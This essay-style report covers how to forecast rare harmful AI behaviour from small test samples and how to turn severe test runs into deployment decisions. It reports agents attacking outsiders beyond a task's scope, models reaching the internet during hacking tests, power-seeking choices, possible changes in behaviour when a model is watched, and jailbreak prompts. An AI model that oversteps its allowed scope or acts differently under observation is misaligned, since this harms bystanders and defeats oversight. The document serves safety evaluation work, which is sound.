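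### Does one confirmed case matter without a rate?

AISI can't say how likely the behaviour in the July incident is elsewhere, but it considers the behaviour significant enough to warrant attention because it is "possible, sustained, and new". This reasoning is sound, within limits, because one confirmed case disproves a claim that a model never does something. AISI had relied on such a claim when it assumed that models with alignment training didn't need explicit warnings about deceiving people. One run showed that the assumption was unsafe, and waiting for a precise rate would have exposed more people to the same agents.

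The opposing argument is that almost any behaviour is possible under some conditions. We can know that an action is possible without knowing whether to expect it once in ten runs or once in ten million, and those rates call for very different precautions. OpenAI makes a related point about the six incidents ITPro describes, warning that reports of individual cases don't reflect how often its models misbehave.

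Anthropic has published some evidence that severe cases are rare across its wider use of models. After four incidents in which Claude models acted on the open internet during hacking tests, Anthropic scanned a large collection of transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged transcripts. The review found the four known incidents and no others as severe. All four came from evaluations built by one partner, in which a misconfiguration gave the model internet access that it had been told it didn't have. This suggests that the behaviour is concentrated in unusual conditions, assuming the review rarely missed a case.

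One confirmed case is enough to justify stricter containment. An evaluator who has seen an agent attack a stranger should make sure the next agent can't reach strangers, whatever the rate of such attacks. AISI is therefore adding tighter network controls and live monitoring. But a single case can't support a comparison between two models, or a claim that ordinary users face much danger.

The July results also go beyond a single outlier, since nine of 43 runs included harmful actions and replays repeatedly reproduced the most serious attack. Even allowing for agents that copied each other, this is good evidence that Mythos 5 will sometimes attack outsiders when given a hard hacking task with an open connection and no filters. There is almost no evidence about how it behaves under other conditions.

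### Which further runs would help?

The easiest improvement is to give every run its own fresh copy of a simulated internet, so that no agent can find what another has left. These runs would measure how often Mythos 5 leaves the scope of a test on its own. A second set of runs could include the abandoned accounts and invitations from the start. The difference between the two sets would show how strongly one agent's actions affect the next agent's behavior.

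Evaluators could then change one condition at a time. The most useful comparison is between tasks the agent can solve within scope and tasks it can't. Suppose the rate is 21% on impossible tasks and 5% on solvable ones. Detecting that difference with 80% probability would take roughly 70 to 80 independent runs of each kind, and AISI had 43 runs in total for Mythos 5. If the rate fell that far on solvable tasks, the impossibility of the original task would explain much of the incident, but if it stayed near 21%, the model's general conduct would be a better explanation.

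Evaluators should also vary the wording of the scope and report a separate rate for each version of the instructions. For Astra, they could also replace the automated reply with a plain refusal. If Astra stopped when refused, its earlier attacks would look more like a response to an ambiguous answer. If it continued, the case for a dangerous propensity would be much stronger.

Varying the scenario matters too, because many runs on one network provide little evidence about how a model behaves on others. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore built 100 different simulated scenarios and tested eight models on them. Each scenario gives the model a security challenge and tests whether it attacks people who have nothing to do with the challenge. However, the scenarios cover only security challenges, and all were run with the classifiers off.

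Realistic runs, with normal filters, ordinary tasks and few signs of a simulation, are the hardest to arrange. OpenAI's 54,000 coding tasks come closest, at least for its own staff's use. If Mythos 5 completed 300 independent runs of this kind without an unsanctioned action, its rate in those conditions would probably be below 1%, and the July figure would mainly apply to difficult hacking tasks without safeguards. Evaluators would also need to vary the clues that a run is simulated. If the rate changed as those clues became less obvious, even a long series of runs without an unsanctioned action might reflect the model's response to signs of being watched.

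## Can a few extreme runs forecast what happens in mass use?

Three hundred harmless runs suggest that a model's rate of harmful actions is below 1%. But a rate just under 1% would produce nearly 10,000 harmful actions in a million runs. Companies whose models answer billions of queries a day need to know about far lower rates. They can't run enough tests to measure those rates directly, so they have to extrapolate from small samples.

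### The arithmetic of scale

If each query has a chance p of a harmful result, n queries produce n × p harmful results on average. If the queries are also independent, the chance of at least one harmful result is 1 − (1 − p)^n. When p is one in a million, a million queries produce one harmful result on average, and the chance of at least one is 63%. A billion queries produce 1,000 on average.

If a model shows a harmful behaviour once in a million queries, a test of 1,000 queries would miss it 99.9% of the time. By the rule of three, a developer would need three million harmless results to be 95% confident that the rate is below one in a million. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman and Gillman, 2026) concludes that events developers almost never see in testing will occur often enough to matter after release.

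The expected number of harmful results is the same whether or not they occur independently, but the 63% chance of at least one assumes that they do. Suppose harmful results always come in groups of ten, perhaps because agents copy each other, as they may have in AISI's July incident. A million queries would still produce one harmful result on average, but the chance of getting any would fall to about 10%, and if any occurred there would be at least ten.

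For model A, the estimated severe rate of 4% applies to each attempt at one hacking task. If the model receives a billion queries and one in a million is an attempt at this kind of attack, there would be 1,000 attempts and about 40 severe results, with a range of 5 to 137 because the rate is uncertain. If one query in 10,000 is such an attempt, the estimate rises to 4,000 severe results. The 50 runs don't measure how many users will try this, so that number has to come from usage data or from judgements about attackers.

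### Failures per 100,000 queries

Broadwater (2026) multiplied measured failure rates by query volume in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*. He gave four models 90 prompts from a safety benchmark, five from each of 18 risk categories. He ran each prompt at temperature 0, first three times, as a typical benchmark might, and then 100 times. Two of the models, Gemma 3N E4B and GPT-OSS-20B, scored nearly the same in the short test (0.978 and 0.989 out of 1). The longer test implied about 19,500 failures per 100,000 queries for Gemma and 7,800 for GPT-OSS.

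These totals depend heavily on what counts as a failure.

| What counts as a failure | Gemma, per 100,000 | GPT-OSS, per 100,000 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers only | 5,361 | 1,262 | 4.2 |
| Also answers that don't clearly refuse | 19,504 | 1,715 | 11.4 |
| Also gibberish | 19,504 | 7,821 | 2.5 |

Most of GPT-OSS's failures were gibberish, which is inconvenient but not catastrophic. The prompts also came from a safety benchmark, so the figures apply to 100,000 prompts of that kind rather than 100,000 ordinary queries.

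Broadwater attributes the contrast with the short test to repeated sampling, but I doubt that fully explains it. More repeats wouldn't systematically lower a model's average score. Under the study's scoring rule, the answers in Gemma's longer test would earn about 0.88, compared with 0.978 in the short test on the same prompts. Chance is unlikely to produce a gap that large over 270 answers, so something else probably differed between the two tests.

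### Forecasting from the riskiest queries

Multiplying a failure rate by the volume of use only works if the test has produced some failures. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), a study led by Anthropic researchers, describes a method for cases where it has produced none. Even if a model refuses a query nearly every time, the query can have a small chance of producing a harmful answer, which the researchers call its elicitation probability, p. A developer can estimate p by sampling many answers to the same query, or calculate it directly when the harmful answer is one fixed phrase.

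Most queries have a tiny p, and much of the risk comes from the few with the highest. A larger deployment will include riskier queries than any in the test, and the method estimates how much riskier. It has four steps:

1. Measure p for each of the m test queries.
2. Convert each p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), using natural logarithms. The score rises with p, and it spreads out probabilities that would otherwise crowd together near zero.
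3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line, log S = aψ + b, where S is the share of test queries that score at least ψ.
4. Extend the line. In a deployment of n queries, the riskiest should be roughly the one-in-n case, so set S to 1/n and solve for ψ, which gives ψ = −(log n + b)/a. Then convert ψ back into a probability.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest or smallest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, the maximum of many independent draws, suitably rescaled, tends towards one of three families of distribution. One of these is the Gumbel distribution, whose upper tail becomes a straight line when log S is plotted against ψ. Jones and colleagues assume that the scores belong to this family, and so call their approach the Gumbel-tail method. The theory doesn't guarantee that the scores do, so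 they support the assumption with their results and an analogy to other regularities in language models.

Suppose a developer tests 1,000 queries. The riskiest has an elicitation probability of 1% and the tenth riskiest has 0.1%. To keep the arithmetic short, we can draw the line through these two points instead of fitting all ten. This gives a ≈ −5.7 and b ≈ −15.6.

| Queries | −log p of the riskiest query | Score ψ | Elicitation probability p |
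|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 6.91 | −1.93 | 0.1% |
| 1,000 (measured) | 4.61 | −1.53 | 1% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 3.07 | −1.12 | 4.6% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 2.05 | −0.72 | 13% |
| 1,000,000 (forecast) | 1.36 | −0.31 | 26% |

Each tenfold increase in queries multiplies −log p by two thirds. This is a power law, meaning that multiplying one quantity by a fixed factor always multiplies the other by a fixed factor.

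The forecast is sensitive to the highest measurements. The forecast for 100,000 queries would be 29% if the riskiest test query had a p of 2%, but 4% if its p were 0.5%. Fitting the line to ten points makes it steadier, though ten is still a small number.

### Three kinds of deployment risk

The same line can answer different questions about a deployment. Jones and colleagues define three measures:

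- Worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability among the n queries. In the example, it is 13% for 100,000 queries.
- Behaviour frequency is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen level. In the example, about one query in 51,000 exceeds 10%.
- Aggregate risk is the chance of at least one harmful answer when the model answers each of the n queries once.

Aggregate risk can be high even when no single query is very dangerous. Adding up the forecast probabilities for the riskiest 1% of the 100,000 queries gives an expected total of about five harmful answers, so the chance of at least one is over 99%. A developer who looked only at the worst query would see that it produces a harmful answer about one time in eight and might conclude that the model was fairly safe.

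The right measure depends on the threat. An attacker who wants a prompt that works reliably, perhaps to share with others, needs a query with a high p, so worst-query risk and behaviour frequency are the relevant measures. If a single harmful answer could do serious damage, the developer should look at aggregate risk.

### How accurate were the forecasts?

In their main tests, Jones and colleagues used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base model of each (the version before training as an assistant). These models date from 2024 and are now several generations old. Another model wrote 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. The researchers used 100 to 1,000 of these queries to forecast the worst-query risk among 10,000 to 90,000 others, then compared the forecast with the measured value.

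For comparison, they fitted a log-normal distribution, which amounts to fitting a bell curve to all the scores and so mostly reflects ordinary queries.

| Worst-query risk | Gumbel-tail method | Log-normal fit |
|---|---|---|
| Average error, in powers of ten | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of forecasts that were too low | 34% | 72% |

The Gumbel-tail forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but the average error was larger, at 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by at least 3.5 powers of ten on average, or a factor of about 3,000. The method is therefore usually roughly right but sometimes extremely wrong, and a developer with only one forecast can't tell which. However, the true probabilities were so small that even these errors averaged less than two percentage points.

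The lower share of underestimates is an advantage because an underestimate could lead a developer to release a dangerous model. The Gumbel-tail method's average error fell by 0.68 powers of ten as the test set grew from 100 to 1,000 queries, while the log-normal fit barely improved. The gap between the methods was wider for behaviour frequency, where the average error was about 0.8 powers of ten for the Gumbel-tail method and 3.7 for the log-normal fit.

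Most of these tests counted only one fixed phrase per topic as a "harmful answer." This made p easy to calculate, but a model can give the same information in other words, so the phrase's probability understates the danger. A smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku came closer to real use. The researchers sampled at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 queries and checked whether a key term appeared anywhere in them. The forecasts had an average error of 0.17 powers of ten, and 75% of the time they correctly predicted when the worst query's p would exceed 50%.

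The method also worked on propensities, at least in multiple-choice tests. Jones and colleagues wrote 100,000 system prompts (standing instructions that set up a model for a particular job) and measured how often each led Claude 3.5 Sonnet to choose a power-seeking or similar option. The method's forecasts of the worst-query probability were off by an average of 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the log-normal fit. But the researchers acknowledge that choosing an option in a multiple-choice test is quite different from taking the action with real tools.

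### Importance sampling

Sampling enough answers to measure a tiny p takes a lot of compute. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) first measured how much testing a single answer can miss. They gave five models 313 harmful requests without any jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around a model's safeguards). For each request, they took each model's single most likely answer, then sampled 10,000 answers at temperature 1.

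| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, one output each | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B look equally safe in the one-output test but differ by ten points in the longer one. The longer test counts a request if even one answer in 10,000 is harmful, so the increase for Llama-3.1-8B doesn't mean that it usually complies.

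An automated judge classified the answers, and the "at least one in 10,000" measure is very sensitive to its false alarms. If the judge wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, it would mark 63% of safe requests as dangerous. But it flagged only 17.9% of Olmo's requests, so its false-alarm rate on Olmo can't have been much above one in 50,000. If it was about as accurate on Llama-3.1-8B, false alarms could explain at most about 18 of the 74 points.

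To avoid taking 10,000 samples each time, Angell and colleagues use importance sampling, a standard technique for estimating rare events. They sample from a modified version of the model that gives harmful answers more often, then correct for the modification by weighting each answer. With k sampled answers, the estimate is:

estimated p = (1/k) × Σ [P(answer) / Q(answer)] × h(answer)

P is the probability that the original model would give that answer, Q is the probability that the modified one would, and h is 1 if the answer is harmful and 0 if not.

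Suppose the original model gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 samples and the modified model gives one once in ten, with every harmful answer exactly 1,000 times more likely under the modified model. Among 500 samples from the modified model, about 50 are harmful. Each has a weight of 0.001, so the estimated rate for the original model is 50 × 0.001 / 500, or one in 10,000. If the 500 samples came from the original model instead, they would contain no harmful answer 95% of the time.

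In practice, the weights vary between answers, and a few large ones can dominate the estimate. The modified model also has to be able to produce every harmful answer that the original can, or the estimate will miss some of the risk. Even so, Angell and colleagues needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples to match the results of ordinary sampling.

That comparison leaves out requests for which 10,000 ordinary samples contained no harmful answer, so it can't confirm the lowest estimates. For one request, the method estimated Phi-4's probability of a harmful answer at five in a trillion, which is too low to check with any feasible amount of ordinary sampling.

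These estimates could replace the fixed phrases in Jones and colleagues' forecasts, removing one of the main weaknesses of that work. But the technique requires access to the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), so outside evaluators usually can't use it on a closed model.

### Many attempts at many tasks

Mass use also means that people try the same thing repeatedly. If a task has a fixed success rate p, the chance that k independent attempts all fail shrinks exponentially as k grows. Earlier studies found a slower decline in failures when they averaged over many maths problems or jailbreak prompts. The negative logarithm of the average rate of success within k attempts followed a power law in k. This quantity nearly equals the average failure rate once failures are rare.

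Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, explain how both patterns can be true. Repeated attempts soon solve the easy tasks, and after that nearly all the remaining failures come from tasks with tiny success rates. If there are enough such tasks, the average failure rate falls slowly even though the failure rate on each task falls exponentially.

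Suppose success rates are spread evenly between 0% and 100% across a large set of tasks. The share of tasks still unsolved after k attempts is then 1/(k + 1) on average, or about 9% after 10 attempts and 1% after 100. If every task instead had a 50% success rate, the same average, only 0.1% would remain unsolved after 10 attempts.

More generally, the failure rate after k attempts falls in proportion to k^(−b) when the density of tasks with per-attempt success rate p is proportional to p^(b − 1) near p = 0. Schaeffer and colleagues prove that the power law requires a tail of this kind. Their account also explains why Llama 3 8B was an exception in the jailbreak data. Every prompt succeeded against it within the permitted number of attempts, so there was no group of prompts with success rates near zero, and its failure rate fell faster than any power law.

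Many researchers forecast success at large k by fitting a straight line to results at small k, plotted with both axes logarithmic. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, identify several problems with this method. The points all come from the same runs, so they aren't independent, and some are much noisier than others. A small sample may also show only the early part of the curve. If failures fall quickly at first and slowly later, a line fitted to the early part will predict too many successes.

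They instead estimate how success rates are distributed across tasks. They assume that the rates follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, and fit the curve to the number of successes and attempts on each task. They then average 1 − (1 − p)^k, the chance of at least one success in k attempts, over that curve. They also sample the hardest tasks more, because success at large k depends almost entirely on them. With 10,000 samples in total, they forecast the results of 10,000 samples per task more accurately than the older methods did.

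A developer should still be careful with forecasts for tasks the model never completed. After 50 failures, the model's success rate on a task might be 1% or 0.001%, or the task might be impossible for it. The data from that task can't distinguish well between these cases, so the forecast depends on the assumed shape of the curve, and this assumption rules out impossible tasks. For a dangerous task, the assumed shape could determine whether the forecast shows a serious risk over 10,000 attempts.

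### Do test queries resemble real ones?

All these forecasts assume that the test queries come from the same distribution as the queries in real use. Angell and colleagues provide good evidence that this assumption is fragile. They had another model reword 309 of the harmful requests in 25 ways each, without trying to make them more effective. The rewordings often changed the probability of a harmful answer by several powers of ten. For one request about spreading xenophobia, the estimated probability that Phi-4 would give a harmful answer rose from about one in a million to 19%.

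A developer can respond by testing many wordings. Angell and colleagues used 30% of the reworded queries to predict the worst-case risk in the other 70%, with good results. But they split the queries at random, so most requests probably had versions in both groups. The test shows that the method can predict risk for new wordings of familiar requests, but provides much less evidence about new kinds of request.

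*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) reports a similar problem with another behaviour, excessive use of computing resources. Across ten open-weight and two frontier models, its estimates of how often this happened varied substantially with the model and the distribution of prompts.

A small group of unusual users can substantially raise the overall harm rate. Suppose the harm rate on ordinary queries is one in a million, but one query in 1,000 comes from a group whose rate is one in 1,000. This group adds another one in a million to the overall rate, doubling it. A test of 1,000 randomly chosen queries would include none from the group 37% of the time.

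Queries from past use or a small public trial are therefore better than invented ones, though they can't represent uses that people haven't thought of yet. OpenAI's simulations of ordinary use address this problem, but *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* points out that such simulations are less precise for rarer events. The 54,218 coding tasks described earlier would miss a one-in-a-million behaviour about 95% of the time.

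### Is the tail visible in the sample?

The Gumbel-tail method assumes that the ten riskiest test queries show how risk grows at larger scales. This assumption fails if the worst behaviour has a separate cause. For example, a model might behave harmfully only after a particular phrase that appears in one query in ten million. If a test of 1,000 queries didn't include the phrase, the line fitted to the ten riskiest would describe only ordinary failures.

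Jones and colleagues tested forecasts across at most three powers of ten, but they expect the method to extend to billions of queries with only slightly more extrapolation. I think this is too optimistic. Going from 1,000 queries to a billion is six powers of ten, and in one of their experiments the forecasts tended to be too high by an amount that grew as they extrapolated further. A developer can't cleanly check the forecast against a real deployment of that size beforehand, so it would be relying on the extrapolation at a scale where nobody has tested it.

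The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* proposes a way to detect risks that never appear in a sample. The method models how a network's internal activity is distributed from one layer to the next, then calculates the probability of a catastrophic output without finding an input that causes one. If a catastrophe required 20 internal features to be active at once, and each was active 1% of the time, treating them as independent would give an estimate of 0.01^20, or 10^−40. But if they always switched on together, the true probability would be 1%. The researchers acknowledge that their experiments had not surpassed methods based on importance sampling, so the proposal remains a research direction that developers cannot yet use.

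### Do users adapt?

Jones and colleagues study attackers who don't adjust their queries in response to the model's answers, and Kazdan and colleagues assume that every attempt has the same chance of success. An attacker might instead learn from each failure. If the chance of success started at 0.1% and doubled with each attempt, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts would be about 72%, compared with 1% if each attempt's chance stayed at 0.1%.

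Users can also publish prompts that work. Thousands of people may then send the same prompt, and a query that was one in a million during testing becomes common. Worst-query risk is the most useful measure here because it describes the most effective prompt an attacker might find. If developers block that prompt, a forecast may be too high. A forecast based on fixed queries is therefore most credible for accidental harm, or for the first days after release.

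### Why long agent runs are harder to forecast

Model A's 50 runs can't support a Gumbel-tail forecast. They are repeated attempts at one task, so they provide one elicitation probability of about 4%, not 50. Fitting the line to the severity scores wouldn't help either, because the ten highest are two 92s and eight 17s, with nothing in between to show how the tail falls. Results on long tasks often split into failures and successes like this, while the method needs a measure that rises gradually.

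To use the method properly, the developer would need many different hacking tasks and an elicitation probability for each. Running 1,000 tasks 100 times each would take 100,000 runs, which could use ten trillion tokens at the 100 million that AISI allowed for each attempt at "The Last Ones". When the output is a short, fixed phrase, a developer can calculate its probability without sampling. No such shortcut exists for a cyberattack, because it can succeed by many routes and depends on how other computers respond.

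Importance sampling also becomes less reliable as runs get longer, because an answer's weight is the product of the probability ratios for all its tokens. If the modified model makes each token 1% more likely, the combined ratio is about 2.7 over 100 tokens but more than 10^43 over 10,000. Small variations between runs then produce enormous differences in weight, and one run can determine the whole estimate. Using the modified model for only part of a run reduces this problem. Angell and colleagues suggest extending their method to conversations and to models that reason before answering, but they tested it only on single answers from models that don't reason first.

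A more practical approach is to forecast one stage at a time. If 10% of runs gain access to a network, 10% of those reach a protected machine and 10% of those cause serious damage, the full attack succeeds once in 1,000 runs. Estimating three rates of 10% takes far fewer runs than waiting for a one-in-1,000 event, provided the evaluator can save the state of a run and restart from it. But errors in the estimates also multiply, so if each estimate is twice the true rate, the forecast is eight times too high. The restarts also have to begin from varied states that real runs reached, because some routes into a network may leave the model much better placed to continue the attack than others.

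## How should rare but severe runs change a deployment decision?

Even if a developer could forecast exactly how often model A would complete its attack in real use, it would still have to decide how often is too often. It can't decide this from the 50 runs alone, because the answer also depends on how much damage an attack would do and what would have to be given up to prevent one.

### Risk thresholds and capability thresholds

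A capability threshold limits what a model may be able to do without stronger safeguards, while a risk threshold limits how likely a harm of a given size may be. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives the example of a rule that caps, in percentage points, how much an AI system may raise the chance of cybercriminals causing a stated amount of damage.

Other industries have used risk thresholds for decades. Aviation, for example, limits catastrophic failures to one per billion hours. The UK nuclear industry has two limits for the risk of death to a member of the public. A risk above one in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable, and a risk below one in a million is broadly acceptable. Many industries with two such limits require operators whose risk falls between them to keep reducing it until the cost is grossly out of proportion to the benefit.

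Other industries have no agreed threshold for acceptable risk that AI developers could copy. For an accident with 1,000 deaths, Koessler and colleagues report acceptable yearly probabilities from one in a million to one in 100 billion, depending on the industry and country.

Test results alone don't show whether a model meets a risk threshold. According to *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the US Food and Drug Administration considers three quantities when it assesses medical devices: the chance of a malfunction, the chance that a malfunction harms the patient, and the number of patients exposed. The 50 runs of model A provide an estimate of only the first. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) similarly call capabilities sources of risk, not risks in themselves. They want risk models to estimate the probability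 that harm exceeds a stated level within a stated period, but warn that most current ones treat their inputs as independent, which is rarely justified.

Because such estimates are still unreliable, Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies decide how much risk is acceptable, work out which capabilities would push risk above that level, and base decisions mainly on the resulting capability thresholds. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) finds that developers' capability thresholds are often not tied to the likelihood and severity of harm in this way, which makes the safeguards harder to justify and calibrate.

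### Expected loss, exceedance curves and expected shortfall

Expected loss is the average damage, calculated by multiplying each possible loss by its probability and adding the results. By this measure, a 1% chance of losing $1 billion is equivalent to a certain loss of $10 million.

An exceedance curve gives, for each size of loss, the probability of a loss at least that large. A regulator can set a limit that the curve must stay below. Koessler and colleagues cite one such limit from Dutch nuclear regulation, which allows an accident with 10 deaths once in 100,000 years and one with 100 deaths once in 10 million years. An accident ten times as deadly must therefore be 100 times rarer, whereas a limit on expected deaths would only require it to be ten times rarer.

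Expected shortfall is the average score across a chosen share of the worst runs, such as the worst 5%. For model A's 50 runs, the worst 5% is 2.5 runs, made up of the two that scored 92 and half of one that scored 17. The expected shortfall is therefore (2 × 92 + 0.5 × 17) / 2.5 = 77. The 95th percentile is only 17 because it marks where the worst 5% begins and doesn't reflect how severe the runs beyond that point are.

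*SHARP* (2026) uses expected shortfall as its main measure of social harms such as bias in language models' answers. Models that looked similar on average differed greatly on their worst 5% of prompts.

With the threshold at 80, though, model A's expected shortfall of 77 is below it, as are its mean (20) and 95th percentile (17). Only its maximum of 92 is above. The three-point gap means little, because the expected shortfall would have been 80.2 if the grader had given the two severe runs 96 instead of 92. It would have been 92 if calculated over the worst 4% of runs instead of the worst 5%, and 47 with one severe run instead of two. With a sample of 50, a developer can use expected shortfall to see that the tail needs attention, but it is too unstable to compare with a threshold.

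### Why average scores mislead

A severity score measures how far the model got, not how much damage it would do, so a score of 92 doesn't mean about five times the harm of a score of 17. Suppose that an attack that stalls does no damage and one that succeeds costs its victims $1 billion. If every severe run would succeed against a real target, the expected loss per attempt is 4% of $1 billion, or $40 million, for model A and zero for model B, even though both models have a mean score of 20.

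Converting scores into dollars creates another problem, because catastrophe losses are often heavy-tailed, meaning a few extreme cases account for much of the total. Suppose that 999 out of 1,000 attacks cost $1 million each and the other costs $10 billion. The true average is about $11 million, but a sample of 50 attacks would practically never give an average close to that. It would miss the extreme case 95% of the time and give an average of $1 million. If it included the extreme case once, the average would be about $201 million.

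Some heavy-tailed distributions have no finite average. If losses ten times as large are only ten times rarer, each tenfold increase in size adds the same amount to the expected loss, so the total grows without bound. Real losses have some upper limit, but the average then depends mostly on what limit the analyst chooses.

Perrier (2025), in *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk*, models one way that AI could cause such losses. In the model, damage is zero until some property of the system, such as the resources it has, passes a critical point, and can then become very large. The probability of extreme damage therefore depends closely on the probability of passing that point. This is a toy model without data, and whether its losses are heavy-tailed depends on assumptions about how the critical property varies. It gives developers a reason to take the possibility seriously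 but doesn't estimate its size.

### When are safeguards worth their cost?

A simple cost rule combines these quantities. Let p be the probability of severe harm without safeguards, C the cost of the safeguards, and L the loss they would avert if the harm were otherwise going to happen. Safeguards are worth adding when:

p > C / L

Suppose model A's safeguards would cost $20 million a year, including the cost to legitimate users whose requests they block. A successful attack would do $1 billion of damage, and the safeguards would stop 80% of such attacks, so L is $800 million. The developer should add the safeguards if p exceeds 20 / 800, or 2.5%.

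Here p is the probability of harm over a year of deployment, not the 4% from the test. Suppose the developer expects ten serious attackers a year, each making ten attempts. It also guesses that an attacker who succeeds at the test task has a 1-in-50 chance of doing the same to a real, defended company. The table shows the results for the estimated severe rate and for both ends of its 95% interval.

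| Severe rate per run | Chance of success in ten attempts | Probability of harm in a year | Expected loss averted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 5% | 1% | $8 million |
| 4% | 34% | 6.5% | $52 million |
| 13.7% | 77% | 14% | $115 million |

At the central estimate, the safeguards avert $52 million of expected loss for $20 million, so the developer should add them. If the low estimate is right, adding them would waste $12 million, but if the high estimate is right, leaving them out would cost a net $95 million.

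Heavy tails strengthen the case for safeguards. If one successful attack in 100 did $200 billion of damage instead of $1 billion, the average loss per success would be about $3 billion. That would lower the rule's threshold for safeguards to about 0.8%, which even the low estimate exceeds.

Ziosi and colleagues note that cost-benefit analysis is poorly suited to decisions with high uncertainty and harms that are hard to quantify. The one in 50 figure is a guess, and the result depends on it. But the calculation shows that, at the central severe rate, the developer could leave out the safeguards only if the figure were below about one in 130. Experts may be able to judge whether a figure that low is plausible even if they can't agree on an exact number.

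The rule also gives the wrong answer if the developer counts only its own losses. A company that expected to pay for a tenth of the damage would put L at $80 million and skip the safeguards unless p exceeded 25%. For this reason, Koessler and colleagues argue that regulators rather than companies should ideally set the acceptable level of risk.

### The single-run rule

Developers also need a rule for turning test results into a decision. The strictest option is to treat the capability threshold as crossed after any confirmed severe run. (Confirmed means that someone has read the transcript and found a genuine result.)

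The argument for this rule is that a capability threshold concerns what a model can do, and one successful run shows that the model has the capability. *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) similarly treats the highest level of danger that any test detects as a lower bound on how dangerous a system is. The paper assumes that tests never give false positives, so it supports the rule only for confirmed runs. The rule is also hard to evade, because a developer can't argue that a success was too rare to matter.

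But rarity matters for some threats, and the rule treats a model that succeeds once in 1,000 runs the same as one that succeeds every time. The rule also becomes stricter the more a developer tests. If a developer tests 40 tasks with 50 runs each, a model with a severe rate of 0.1% on every task has an 86% chance of producing at least one severe run.

Supporters can reply that the developer should fix the number of runs in advance. With 50 runs on one task, the rule would catch a model with a severe rate of 0.1% only 5% of the time and one with a rate of 4% about 87% of the time. Fixing the number makes results comparable between companies that use the same task and equally good elicitation. But the rule then no longer depends only on whether the model can do something, because the number of runs determines which rates the rule will usually catch.

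### The upper-bound rule

Another option is to set a limit on the rate of severe runs and treat the threshold as crossed unless the evidence shows that the model's rate is below that limit. The developer calculates an upper confidence bound on the model's rate, and the model passes only if the bound is below the limit.

*Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) proposes a system based on aircraft certification. A public authority first sets the acceptable failure probability and the range of inputs to which it applies. A statistical tool then estimates an upper bound on the failure rate without access to the model's internals. This separates the political judgement about acceptable risk from the technical measurement, so a developer can't adjust the limit after seeing the result.

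Their tool wouldn't suit model A. It assumes that a network's confidence scores follow a bell curve, or can be mathematically transformed to follow one, which isn't always true. It also treats failures as random accidents, while the danger from model A comes from people who deliberately look for successes. A developer could keep the two stages but replace the tool with a count of severe runs and an exact bound.

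The main drawback is the number of runs required. Model B had no severe runs in 50, but its upper bound is still 5.8%, so it would fail any limit below that. This could hold back many harmless models. Angell and colleagues offer their more efficient sampling method as a guide to deployment decisions, but so far it suits only short answers.

A better defence of the rule is that the developer should bear the burden of proof. A company that can't afford enough runs to show that a model is safe without safeguards can still release it with them. This is reasonable when the drawbacks of the safeguards are small compared with the possible harm, and much less so when they would make the model useless for its main purpose.

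### The alert rule

Under the alert rule, a severe run trips an alert threshold, and the developer then applies temporary safeguards and does more tests. It decides whether the capability threshold has been crossed only after it has the results. Koessler and colleagues similarly suggest that exceeding a risk threshold could trigger in-depth evaluations, possibly by outside testers.

Temporary restrictions fit the cost rule well. One severe run is weak evidence of how often such runs occur, but it may be enough to justify a few weeks of restrictions, which cost much less than permanent ones. The developer can then spend its testing budget where there is a sign of danger.

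One objection is that companies will explain the alerts away. Bova and colleagues describe how developers under a tight deadline may dismiss early warnings as false positives and then design new tests to justify the dismissal. Companies could also use temporary safeguards to put off a decision indefinitely.

The developer can respond to this pressure by writing down, before the first run, how many further runs an alert requires, who will do them and what result would clear the model. If the tests aren't finished by the release date, the safeguards stay in place. These rules don't remove the pressure, but they make it much easier for outsiders to see when a developer has given in to it.

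The alert rule also works only if the developer can add safeguards later. A developer can't recall every copy of a model's weights once it has published them, so it would have to finish the follow-up tests before release.

### What the rules reward

The single-run rule, like any rule based on the maximum, penalises developers who test more, and a company that ran no tests would always pass. Under the upper-bound rule, an untested model has an upper bound of 100% and fails, so a company with a safe model has a reason to test it thoroughly.

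However, a developer can lower a severe rate by adding easy runs. Suppose model A's developer adds 150 runs, all harmless, on tasks that give the model no opportunity to attack anything. The severe rate falls from 4% to 1%, and its upper bound from 12.1% to 3.1%, although the model is as dangerous as before. (The 12.1% is a one-sided bound, so it is slightly lower than the 13.7% at the top of the two-sided interval.) Adding easy runs also lowers a mean score or an expected shortfall. To prevent this, the developer has to calculate a separate bound for each dangerous task, or let someone else set the mix of tasks in advance.

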